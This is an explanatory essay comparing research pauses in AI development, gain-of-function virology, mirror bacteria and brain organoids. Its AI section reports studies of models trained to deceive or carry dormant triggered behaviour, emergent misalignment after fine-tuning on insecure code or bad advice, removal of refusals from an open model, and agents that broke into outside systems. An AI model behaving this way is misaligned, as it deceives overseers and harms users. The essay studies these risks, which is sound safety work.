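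The number of trials after a repair also matters. Suppose a model tried to get round a restriction in 5% of its long tasks before the repair. By the rule of three, 60 clean tasks afterwards would still be consistent with a 5% rate, so they would not show an improvement. The company would need about 600 clean tasks to show that the rate had fallen to 0.5%. If each task lasts two days and the company can run 100 at once, that test takes 12 days, about as long as OpenAI's pauses in August and September. A company under pressure to restart may run fewer tasks.

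### Pausing while others continue

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause development and deployment. GovAI explains that its main justification was a collective action problem, since the total risk depends on what every leading developer does. If one careful company stopped, the least careful would "set the pace", according to the policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The careful company also could no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

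The argument that pausing achieves little because competitors will continue has some force for a general danger, such as the world getting hacking tools too early. It is much weaker when the danger comes from the company's own laboratory. If a model in training might break into someone else's computers, pausing the run prevents that harm whatever competitors do. Every company can also make this argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause.

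Anthropic later delayed training without any promise from its competitors, so dropping the pledge did not rule out pausing alone. But a company can skip a voluntary delay when it becomes expensive. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. If the negotiations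 failed, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

How much of its lead a company loses by pausing depends on what it delays. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back each release by six months, their Chinese competitors would have to wait about six months longer for models to learn from, so the real gap might hardly change. Restricting the computing power or methods that American companies use would shrink their lead, though ChinaTalk thinks they would probably keep some of it.

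By this estimate, a country worried about competition would lose the least of its lead by delaying release. But that leaves the most capable models running inside the companies for longer, which is what alarmed the employees Mills spoke to. A pause in training addresses that danger but would give up more of the lead.

Both companies have asked for rules that would bind their competitors too. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that in June Anthropic called for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or pause frontier AI. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed common standards so that companies taking more precautions would not fall behind. It said it had paused its most capable models without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, and that doing so had hurt its competitive position. The Greek trade site InfoCom notes that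 OpenAI did not specify how anyone would enforce the limits.

These companies also have commercial reasons to want such rules. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute says he thinks many of the safety concerns are sincere, but also that cheaper competitors threaten both OpenAI and Anthropic. Rules that are expensive to follow could protect them from smaller companies. That is a reason to have someone else write the rules and check compliance, but the incidents that prompted the rules still happened.

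## Whether to create more dangerous viruses or mirror bacteria

Half a century before AI companies did, biologists had to decide whether to pause their own research. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another, making *recombinant DNA*. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, combined DNA from SV40, a monkey tumour virus, with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Some colleagues feared that bacteria carrying such DNA might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. Berg recalls in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* that after he described the work at a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about eighty people discussed the hazards and prospects until midnight.

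*Trust in Science* describes a letter that Berg and other leading molecular biologists published in 1974, asking for a voluntary halt to two kinds of experiment. One would put genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into self-copying DNA. The other would combine self-copying DNA with DNA from tumour viruses and other animal viruses.

In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to lift most of the halt. They matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Riskier work needed better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few experiments stayed off limits. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the agreement into guidelines for the research it funded, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared hazards failed to appear.

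Critics think the meeting's scope was too narrow. It dealt with laboratory safety and left out biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people. The public was already worried about genetic engineering of people, and *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* recounts that a medical magazine tried to reassure its readers about it in 1973. Most of the people setting the limits also belonged to the profession that wanted to do the experiments. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* reports that the Yale scientist Francis Black complained about the cost of safety precautions at an earlier Asilomar meeting. He argued that researchers trying to control cancer should accept some risk, even if five or ten people lost their lives.

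The critics are right that rules for doing an experiment safely don't settle whether anyone should do it, a question that arose again in 2011.

### Bird flu that spreads between ferrets

The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. In September 2011, at a conference in Malta, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his laboratory had produced a version that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual animal model for human flu. He called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, all the mutations in Fouchier's virus already existed in natural bird flu strains, though not all in the same one.

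This is the best-known example of *gain-of-function research*. In the policy debate, the term usually means experiments that make a pathogen spread more easily or do more harm.

An American advisory board first recommended that the two teams publish their findings without the methods, in case someone used the methods to make a weapon. It later approved revised versions in full, and both papers appeared in 2012. Flu researchers had meanwhile begun a voluntary pause. They planned for it to last 60 days, according to *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates*. It ran from January 2012 to February 2013, according to *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016), an ethical analysis that the NIH commissioned.

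Leaving out the methods would not have prevented a laboratory accident, and accidents soon became the main worry. In 2014, after American government laboratories had mishandled anthrax, smallpox and H5N1, the government stopped funding new experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. The pause lasted until 2017, and according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, agency heads could make exceptions only for research that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

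### Two estimates of the same danger

The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health-security expert Thomas Inglesby supported the pause. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, estimated the danger by multiplying two probabilities:

P(pandemic) = P(someone catches the virus in the laboratory) × P(it then spreads out of control)

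The estimated chance of a laboratory infection comes from American accident reports, which recorded four infections in biosafety level 3 laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. The estimated chance that an infection starts a pandemic comes from simple models of flu outbreaks, which gave 5% to 60%. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work.

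They also used accident records from the government's infectious-disease institute, which showed three infections in 634,500 hours of work, or about 1% per full-time worker per year. That rate gives a 0.05% to 0.6% chance of a pandemic per worker-year.

Past flu pandemics infected between 24% and 38% of the world's population. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that an altered bird flu would kill between 1% and 60% of the people who caught it. In a population of 7 billion, that would mean 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. (They give the lower figure as 2 million, probably a misprint, since their later arithmetic only works with a figure near 20 million.) The expected toll was roughly 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year.

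Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied a month later that his own laboratory would cause an infection that spread to anyone else far less than once in 33 billion years. He used the same accident reports and the same 5% to 60%, but reduced the risk at seven points. In Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, the two critics disputed every one:

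| Fouchier's adjustment | Divides the risk by about | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Count only virus infections, per person with access, for ten people | 14 | A record with no cases doesn't prove a rate near zero, and people with access vary in how much time they spend inside |
| Airtight cabinets, training and work in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccination of staff | 3 | The vaccine may not work against an altered virus |
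| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The accident record already reflects prompt treatment for many pathogens |
| Infected staff give off less virus | 100 | Probably 5 to 8, if everything works |
| Quarantine | 100 | Somebody has to notice the infection before it spreads |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | The experiments originally aimed to predict danger to people |

Together these divide the risk by about 40 million.

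Fouchier started from the fact that none of the reported infections involved a virus. But by the rule of three, 2,044 laboratory-years without a virus infection are consistent with a rate of 0.15% a year, which is not much lower than the 0.2% estimate he was replacing.

The benefit of quarantine depends heavily on whether staff notice every infection. Fouchier reasoned that an exposed worker in quarantine would meet at most one person in five days, while an adult normally meets about a hundred. If staff missed one infection in ten, quarantine would reduce the average risk only about ninefold, because the missed cases would spread as usual. Antiviral drugs also depend on someone noticing the exposure, so he couldn't multiply the risk reductions from quarantine and drugs as if they were independent.

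His precautions could also fail together if the virus left the building. In the three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014, staff sent infectious material out of a secure laboratory because they thought it was harmless or didn't know it was contaminated. The people who received it had no reason to take special care.

Fouchier was right that his laboratory was stricter than average, and his critics agreed that an estimate should take some account of that. Suppose a neutral assessor divided Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate by 10 for the cabinets and training, 8 for reduced shedding of the virus, 9 for quarantine and 2 for ferrets. The estimate would fall about 1,400-fold, to between one in 14 million and one in 1.4 million a year. With their death tolls, that still gives between one and about 1,100 expected deaths for each year of work.

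Lipsitch and Inglesby also thought that Fouchier's figure should be corrected for the chance that his argument was flawed, using the method Ord and colleagues had proposed. If there were a one-in-1,000 chance that his argument was wrong, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure applied in that case, the risk would be one in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times the highest figure in his range.

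Their estimate also has weaknesses, several of which they listed themselves. The model range of 5% to 60% is very wide, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* reports that none of the 11 recorded American laboratory infections spread to anyone else. Eleven cases are too few to prove much, since they are consistent with onward spread in up to 24% of infections, but they are evidence against the top of the range.

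*Mapping influenza transmission in the ferret model to transmission in humans* (Buhnerkempe, Gostic et al., 2015) compared 240 estimates of flu transmission in ferrets and humans. How easily a subtype spread among ferrets explained 66% of the variation in how easily it spread among people. Ferret experiments are therefore a useful guide, but not reliable enough to show whether a particular altered virus would cause a pandemic.

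The government commissioned its own assessment from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives the assessment's result as a 0.002% to 0.1% chance per year that an accident in this kind of American research would cause a pandemic. This covers all such research in the country, so it is lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate but far higher than Fouchier's. The paper raises the range to 0.016% to 0.8% to account for deliberate misuse and laboratories abroad.

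Small annual risks also add up. In 2017, 14 laboratories were working on bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals, according to *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, ten years of work in all 14 would have a 1.4% to 13% chance of causing a pandemic.

### What the altered viruses were good for

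Defenders of the experiments expected two practical benefits. If health officials knew which mutations helped bird flu spread between mammals, they could look for them in samples from birds and patients and respond sooner. They could also start preparing vaccines before a dangerous strain appeared naturally. CDC scientists said they had sent teams to Cambodia after finding some of these mutations in H5N1 samples there. They also said they had recognized another bird flu virus, H7N9, as an immediate pandemic threat because they found such mutations in it.

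Fouchier added that nature had produced a flu pandemic about every 30 years, so the next one was far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. Even if he is right, the experiments are worth doing only if they reduce the harm from natural pandemics by more than they add. A pandemic every 30 years is a chance of about 3.3% a year. If one laboratory adds a 0.1% chance a year, and a pandemic it caused would be no worse than a natural one, its research has to prevent about 3% of the harm from natural pandemics to break even. On Fouchier's estimate of the accident risk, preventing less than a billionth would be enough. Much of the disagreement about whether the research was worthwhile therefore came from disagreement about how likely accidents were.

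The surveillance benefit is hard to demonstrate. A mutation that makes one strain more dangerous may do nothing in another. The virus that caused the 2009 pandemic lacked one of the mutations on the warning list, so officials relying on the list might have thought it less dangerous. When the mutation appeared in some later samples of that virus, it caused concern but had no detectable effect. CDC's response in Cambodia shows that officials used the research, but not that it led them to the right strain.

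Selgelid doubts that manufacturers would develop or stockpile vaccines against a strain that doesn't yet exist in nature, which weakens the vaccine argument for creating one. Some countries were already stockpiling H5N1 vaccine before the ferret experiments, and Lipsitch and Inglesby saw no sign that the results had changed anyone's preparations.

Selgelid reports that the microbiologists Michael Imperiale and Arturo Casadevall replied to the critics that if ferret results are a poor guide to what happens in people, the risks shrink along with the benefits. Lipsitch and Inglesby partly agreed but thought the benefits would shrink more. If a quarter of the altered strains were dangerous to people, the risk would fall to a quarter of their estimate, which they still considered exceptionally high. But three out of four warnings based on those strains would lead officials to target the wrong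 virus.

A stronger defence of gain-of-function experiments is that they produce knowledge. Before 2011, experts disagreed about whether H5N1 could spread between mammals, and Casadevall and colleagues had argued that only making such a virus could prove that it could. Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale (2023), in *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments*, also point out that scientists used gain-of-function experiments to show that genes are made of DNA, and that cells given new functions now produce insulin and other medicines. These examples are a good reason not to ban everything called gain-of-function. They are a weaker defence of the ferret experiments, since giving a cell the ability to make insulin doesn't create a virus that could start a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby disliked the term "gain-of-function" for the same reason and preferred "potential pandemic pathogens".

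### Safer alternatives, and who agreed to the risk

In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) base their objection to such experiments on the Nuremberg Code, the rules for experiments on people that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. Under the code, researchers may put human life at risk only if the expected benefit is large enough and they can't get it by safer means. The code protects people who take part in experiments, and Lipsitch and Galvani extend it to anyone who might die because of an experiment.

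Selgelid counts whether a safer method exists as one of eight considerations. The others are the importance of the question, the balance of benefits and risks, how manageable the risks are, fairness, democratic government, the quality of the evidence, and acceptance by other countries. An experiment doesn't have to pass all eight, but the worse it does on them, the harder it is to justify.

Whether a safer method exists depends on what researchers want to know. To prove that an H5N1 virus can spread between mammals, somebody may have to make one. To learn which features help flu spread, or to protect more people from it, researchers can use weakened strains, strains for which a vaccine exists, or strains altered so that they can't reproduce outside a laboratory. They could also spend the money on a vaccine that works against many kinds of flu. Lipsitch and Inglesby therefore compare the ferret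 experiments with the next-best use of the same money, rather than with doing nothing. Basic research does bring benefits nobody can foresee, as defenders often say, but the research that would replace these experiments could bring them too.

Even if the experiment has a net benefit, its risks and benefits may be shared unfairly. Laboratory staff know about the danger and can refuse the job. Fouchier's staff were also vaccinated and had antiviral drugs at hand. Nobody asked the laboratory's neighbours or people on other continents whether they accepted the risk. Alta Charo, a bioethicist whom Selgelid quotes, adds that the benefits will go mostly to people in richer countries with better health care. People without access to a flu vaccine may bear more of the risk and get less of the benefit.

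Nobody could ask 7 billion people for their consent, and giving each a veto would block nearly all risky research, including some that would save lives. Selgelid instead proposes a democratic approach, in which policy should reflect what citizens value and how much risk they are willing to take. David Relman, another scientist he quotes, called it unethical to expose so many members of the public to a risk and consult only scientists.

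Selgelid uses an invented example to show why attitudes to risk matter. If nobody does the research, there is a 10% chance of a natural pandemic that kills 100 million people, or 10 million expected deaths. If researchers go ahead, they have a 50% chance of finding control measures that would cut the natural pandemic's death toll to 40 million. There is also a 1.1% chance that an accident or attack starts a pandemic, the worst of which would kill 2.5 billion. Expected deaths are then 9.66 million.

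The research saves 340,000 lives on average, but a cautious public could still reject it because its worst case is 25 times as bad. The research would also do more harm than good on average if the chance of finding measures in time for a natural pandemic were 40% instead of 50%, because the expected toll would rise to 10.26 million.

Democratic approval in one country isn't enough either, because a virus can cross borders. Selgelid wants governments to consult one another. When Lipsitch and Inglesby wrote, other countries usually found out about such research only when a journal published it.

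### From funding pause to funding ban

The pause ended in 2017, when the US health department adopted a framework for deciding whether to fund research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. One of its principles dealt with replacing such experiments with safer ones. In *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, Evans (2018) argues that the principle ignored that quite different experiments can serve the same values. For example, someone looking only for a safer way to make the same virus would overlook a better vaccine project.

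In 2024 the government issued a broader policy that covered these pathogens and other research open to misuse under one system. On 5 May 2025, an executive order paused federal funding for what it called "dangerous gain-of-function research". NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists a June 2025 notice about terminating or suspending such projects.

The U.S. government released its replacement for the 2024 policy in July 2026. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called it the first explicit prohibition. The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at home and abroad, and was due to take effect in mid-November 2026. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026)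 explains that the ban applies to any biological agent, listed or not. It covers research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving certain dangerous results, if the consequences for society could be serious.

Under the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a project that might fall under the ban can still get funding after a risk-benefit analysis and a review by an independent body, even though the policy says some research should not go ahead "in any circumstance". The ban's effect therefore depends heavily on who decides whether a project is dangerous. In *Ethical criteria for self-identifying societal risk associated with dangerous gain-of-function research*, Delarosa, Sharkey and Hollo (2025) warned after the executive order that this task would fall largely to committees at the researchers' own institutions. The earlier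 federal review board had included a bioethicist. Delarosa and colleagues propose several layers of review.

Experts quoted in *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026) fear that the restrictions will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Giordano and DiEuliis (2025), in *Dual use and gain-of-function research*, object that American limits don't bind other countries and may let rivals get ahead. Their objection is a better argument against relying on a national ban alone than against having one, because a ban still prevents accidents at home, just as a company's pause in training prevents accidents at that company.

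### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right glove. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. *Mirror bacteria* would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made any, but chemists have made mirror versions of some of their parts, as *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* describes.

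At first, some scientists thought mirror organisms would be unusually safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that George Church and Ed Regis, in their book *Regenesis*, expected the organisms to live apart from the rest of nature. Ordinary viruses wouldn't be able to attack them, so factories could use them without guarding against infection.

In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that this separation is what makes mirror bacteria dangerous. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to respond to mirror ones. The viruses and microbes that control ordinary bacteria might also be ineffective against mirror bacteria. A mirror bacterium that could find enough food might infect people, animals and plants, and spread with little to stop it. Adamala and colleagues concluded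 that nobody should create mirror bacteria, even with built-in weaknesses, without strong evidence that they would be safe. They did not ask for work on mirror molecules to stop, because these can't reproduce and may make good drugs.

Nobody can test the warning about mirror bacteria directly, because none have been made. Researchers can study single steps of the argument. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* (2026), for instance, uses computer simulations which suggest that antibiotics would bind less well to mirror versions of their targets. But a catastrophe would also require the bacteria to feed, grow inside a host and spread. Some scientists object that the debate has concentrated on the dangers and neglected the opportunities. Experts also disagree about how long it would take to make a mirror bacterium.

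*Mirror life at the crossroads* describes symposia in Japan where speakers discussed evolutionary risks and international rules, as well as possible products such as drugs, mirror silk and antibodies that the body's enzymes can't break down. Most of these products are molecules, which chemists may be able to make without a living mirror cell. The risk of creating mirror bacteria should therefore be weighed only against the benefits the bacteria would add, such as cheaper production.

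The case for stopping is stronger for mirror bacteria than it was for the ferret experiments. Fouchier could argue that nature might produce a similar flu virus and that his work would help people prepare. Nobody has found mirror bacteria in nature, so people would probably need protection from them only if somebody made them. Stopping now would also be easier than stopping later, when companies and careers might depend on the work.

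Neither scientists' recommendations nor symposium discussions are binding. The 2026 American policy would probably bar federal funding for making mirror bacteria, because its list of dangerous results includes evading immunity and resisting treatment. But it doesn't cover privately funded work outside institutions that take federal money. Any stricter rule would need a cutoff, because mirror enzymes and mirror protein-making systems are useful for making drugs but are also steps towards a mirror cell.

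## Whether to create AI models and brain tissue with harmful or unknown traits

Medical researchers give mice human diseases to study the diseases and test treatments. Some AI researchers similarly train a model to have a harmful trait, such as a habit of deceiving people, and call the result a *model organism*. As with the ferret experiments, the main worry is that the model could get out or that someone could copy the method. A different risk arises in research on lab-grown human brain tissue, because the tissue itself could suffer.

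### Why researchers train models to deceive

In *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger and colleagues (2023) argued that nobody had strong evidence about the AI failures that worried them most, such as a model behaving well in training so that it can pursue another goal after release. A model that is good at deception will also pass tests for deception, so researchers can't rely on finding one to study. If they build one, they know what it is hiding and can check whether a proposed method finds or removes it. Hubinger and colleagues also hoped that solid evidence would help companies and governments agree on precautions. It would be reassuring if deceptive models proved very hard to make.

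How much a model organism proves depends on how much help it needed:

| How the harmful behaviour arose | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Researchers trained or prompted the model to do it | A model can do it |
| It appeared in training that made it unusually likely | It can arise without direct instruction |
| It appeared in ordinary training | Developers may already be producing it |
| It appeared although developers trained against it | Current precautions may not prevent it |

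One experiment they proposed belongs in the first row. Researchers instruct a model to tell users that it hates them, but reward it for answers that look helpful and harmless. A tag on each input indicates whether the model is in training or in use. The model reasons on a scratchpad that the reward system has no access to. After training, the researchers switch the tag and check whether the model goes back to following the original instruction.

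In 2024, Hubinger and others reported on models with hidden behaviour that stayed dormant until a trigger appeared. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the behaviour could survive standard safety training, including adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond differently. In some cases, this taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they hid the behaviour more effectively. This is good evidence that ordinary safety training can fail to remove a hidden behaviour, but it doesn't show how often a model would develop one by itself.

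In the comments on *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, one reader doubted that such experiments reveal what a model "wants" rather than what it can do. Another replied that researchers could measure how much training it takes to make a model prefer the deceptive policy, and that if it takes a lot, the deception was unlikely to arise by accident.

### When narrow training has broad effects

In 2025, Betley and colleagues adapted data from the 2024 project, consisting of 6,000 programming requests with answers that contained security flaws, and trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on them. Afterwards, the model sometimes gave answers about killing people or taking over the world in response to questions that had nothing to do with code. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*. ("Emergent" here means that narrow training had a broad effect, not that an ability appeared with scale.)

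Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 20% on eight questions the researchers selected afterwards because the answers were interesting, but 6% on 48 questions they had registered beforehand. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not arise when the training data contained secure code, or insecure code presented as educational. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough by themselves to cause it.

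Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on bad advice has the same effect. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any set of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, but training it on correct answers didn't. After training on bad car advice, the model suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and they are harder to spot when people check training data by eye.

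Wang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text, including malicious ones. Making such a character more active would lower the loss on bad car advice, but also bring out the character's other habits. They used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and found ten features that strongly controlled the misalignment. The strongest was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed the misalignment in the retrained versions.

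That feature became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. This is promising for interpretability as an early warning, although the researchers already knew which misbehaviour they were looking for. The misalignment was also easy to reverse, since training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced it to 0.1%.

Later work has made the effect look less general. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open-weight models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Only two models became more misaligned both times, and both had over 200 billion parameters. In five of the seven runs where the effect appeared, stopping the training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill the model had been learning. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six smaller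 models trained on an even mix of bad advice and ordinary chat. Only one became significantly misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that the effect was highly sensitive to minor features of the data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why the effect happens.

Even if developers can usually avoid the effect, it shows why they need broad tests. Few people would think to check whether a model trained on code had started to recommend violence. Partial fixes may also be hard to evaluate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study in which three mitigations reduced misalignment, but some of it still appeared in response to triggers, including harmless prompts. A developer could therefore accidentally produce something like the hidden behaviour that researchers created on purpose in 2024.

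### Making an open model as dangerous as possible

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in 2025, it retrained the larger one to try to make it as dangerous as possible, because attackers would be able to do the same. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They imagined a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

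The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero while preserving its other abilities. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and to find errors that another model had inserted in laboratory procedures. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition challenges and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

The biology version scored lower than OpenAI's o3 on every internal test but one, which it won by a point. OpenAI had placed o3 below High. In outside tests, the biology version matched o3 on average and scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1, a rival open-weight model, with browsing. The hacking training hardly helped. Like the other models tested, the hacking version failed every simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach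 High in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

This still isn't a true worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple. They didn't give rival models the same treatment, so gpt-oss's lead over them in biology may be smaller than it looks. They also warn against judging each open release only by how much it adds to existing models, because several releases could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level.

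### How far the comparison with altered viruses holds

Fouchier's ferret experiments gave a virus a new ability. Training a model to deceive mostly changes how it tends to behave, because it can do much the same things as before. OpenAI's worst-case experiment is closer to Fouchier's, since its purpose was to increase dangerous abilities.

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues responded to the objection that their research could cause a catastrophe. They argued that existing models were too weak to do serious harm, even if deceptive, and said they would only fine-tune existing models and would not release them. This response is much less reassuring for the strongest models of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though no one had set out to make them malicious, and a version of Astra trained to deceive its monitors could probably do far more damage than a similar model from 2023.

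Hubinger and colleagues recommended using the smallest models that can show a given failure. That may still mean a fairly large model, as when the data is insecure code. But Wang and colleagues cite experiments with other data in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Researchers may therefore be able to study the same failure more safely by choosing different data.

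An escaped virus can spread by itself, while a stolen model usually needs someone to run it. But methods for making harmful models are easier to copy than methods for making harmful viruses. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can train it on a few thousand wrong answers, and Wang and colleagues warn that attackers could slip such data into a company's training set. Once the danger is published, companies also know to look for it, and at least in Wang and colleagues' experiments, repairing the model took little effort. Wallace and colleagues published only an outline of their method and kept the altered parameters private. Releasing gpt-oss probably helped attackers more than their paper did.

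Publishing reports about misaligned models could also affect future models, which may train on them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) argues that discussion of AI can be self-fulfilling. Filtering this discussion out of training data may not be enough to prevent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, narrow fine-tuning produced broad misalignment in all four models studied, including the one that was least misaligned beforehand.

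Creating a harmful trait for study is also easier to justify if the trait would appear anyway. Developers are already training more capable models, and some may become deceptive by accident, so it makes sense to study deception first in a weak model under tight control. Developers have much less reason to train a model whose goal is to cause as much suffering as possible. Like mirror bacteria, such a model would probably not exist unless somebody made it, and its escape could be worse.

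Researchers who want the results may underestimate these risks. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), which proposes experiments on models trained to pursue harmful goals, recommends containing those models and having outsiders review the plan. Two of its other experiments would threaten a model with shutdown or punishment, or put it under sustained pressure. If AI systems have interests, these methods could harm the model, so the paper recommends using them only as much as the result requires.

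### Brain tissue that might feel

*Brain organoids* are millimetre-sized clusters of human brain cells grown from stem cells. Scientists can join several into an *assembloid* or transplant them into animals. The Dana Foundation's *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026) explains that researchers studying serious brain disorders have long had to choose between animals, which don't fully reproduce human brain development, and tissue from people who have died.

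Scientists disagree about what makes a system *sentient*, or able to have experiences such as pain. The philosopher Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, a summary of his 2024 book, proposes a way to make decisions without settling this. He sorts systems into three groups:

- **Sentience candidates.** The evidence makes sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is good enough to design precautions.
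- **Investigation priorities.** The evidence falls short, but further research could plausibly change that, and people are treating the system in ways that might call for precautions.
- **Neither.**

He starts from a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering, whether deliberately or through recklessness. He doesn't count suffering as gratuitous if it happens in a defensible activity despite proportionate efforts to prevent it. A laboratory that took suitable precautions could therefore experiment on a sentience candidate if the work was worthwhile.

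Birch (2024) applies this to organoids in *When is a brain organoid a sentience candidate?* He is sceptical that current organoids can feel, because they have no working brainstem, and people agree that brain-dead humans, who also lack one, aren't sentient. But he sees early signs that this could change soon. If an organoid develops or connects to a brainstem that regulates arousal and produces sleep-wake cycles, he would treat it as a sentience candidate. A moratorium or ban on that type of organoid might then be appropriate, or, as a milder precaution, regulation under the laws that already protect research animals.

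Researchers with different theories of consciousness could all accept this rule, and it gives laboratories something definite to look for. But if tissue without a brainstem can feel, the rule would miss it. *Neural organoids* (2026) also favours proportionate precaution and ties its conclusions to the current state of research.

In a commentary on Birch's book, Zuradzki asks Birch to justify more fully why he gives priority to avoiding the mistake of treating a sentient being as if it felt nothing. The opposite mistake, treating something that feels nothing as sentient, could delay treatments for patients. It could also hurt animals, since organoids might replace some animal testing, as 80,000 Hours discusses in an interview with Birch.

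Suppose an organoid has a 1% chance of suffering as much as a mouse would in the same experiment. Replacing one mouse with fewer than 100 organoids would then reduce expected suffering. Nobody has good evidence for the 1% figure, but there is much better evidence that mice can suffer. Strict limits on organoids could do more harm than good if they led researchers to return to animal experiments.

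Mice and rats can already suffer, so researchers who give them human brain cells need to know whether those cells could make the suffering worse or add new kinds of experience.

### A moratorium on artificial suffering

Birch's brainstem rule doesn't help with AI systems, which have no brainstem. A language model's statements about having feelings aren't good evidence that it has them, because it learned to write from people who describe theirs.

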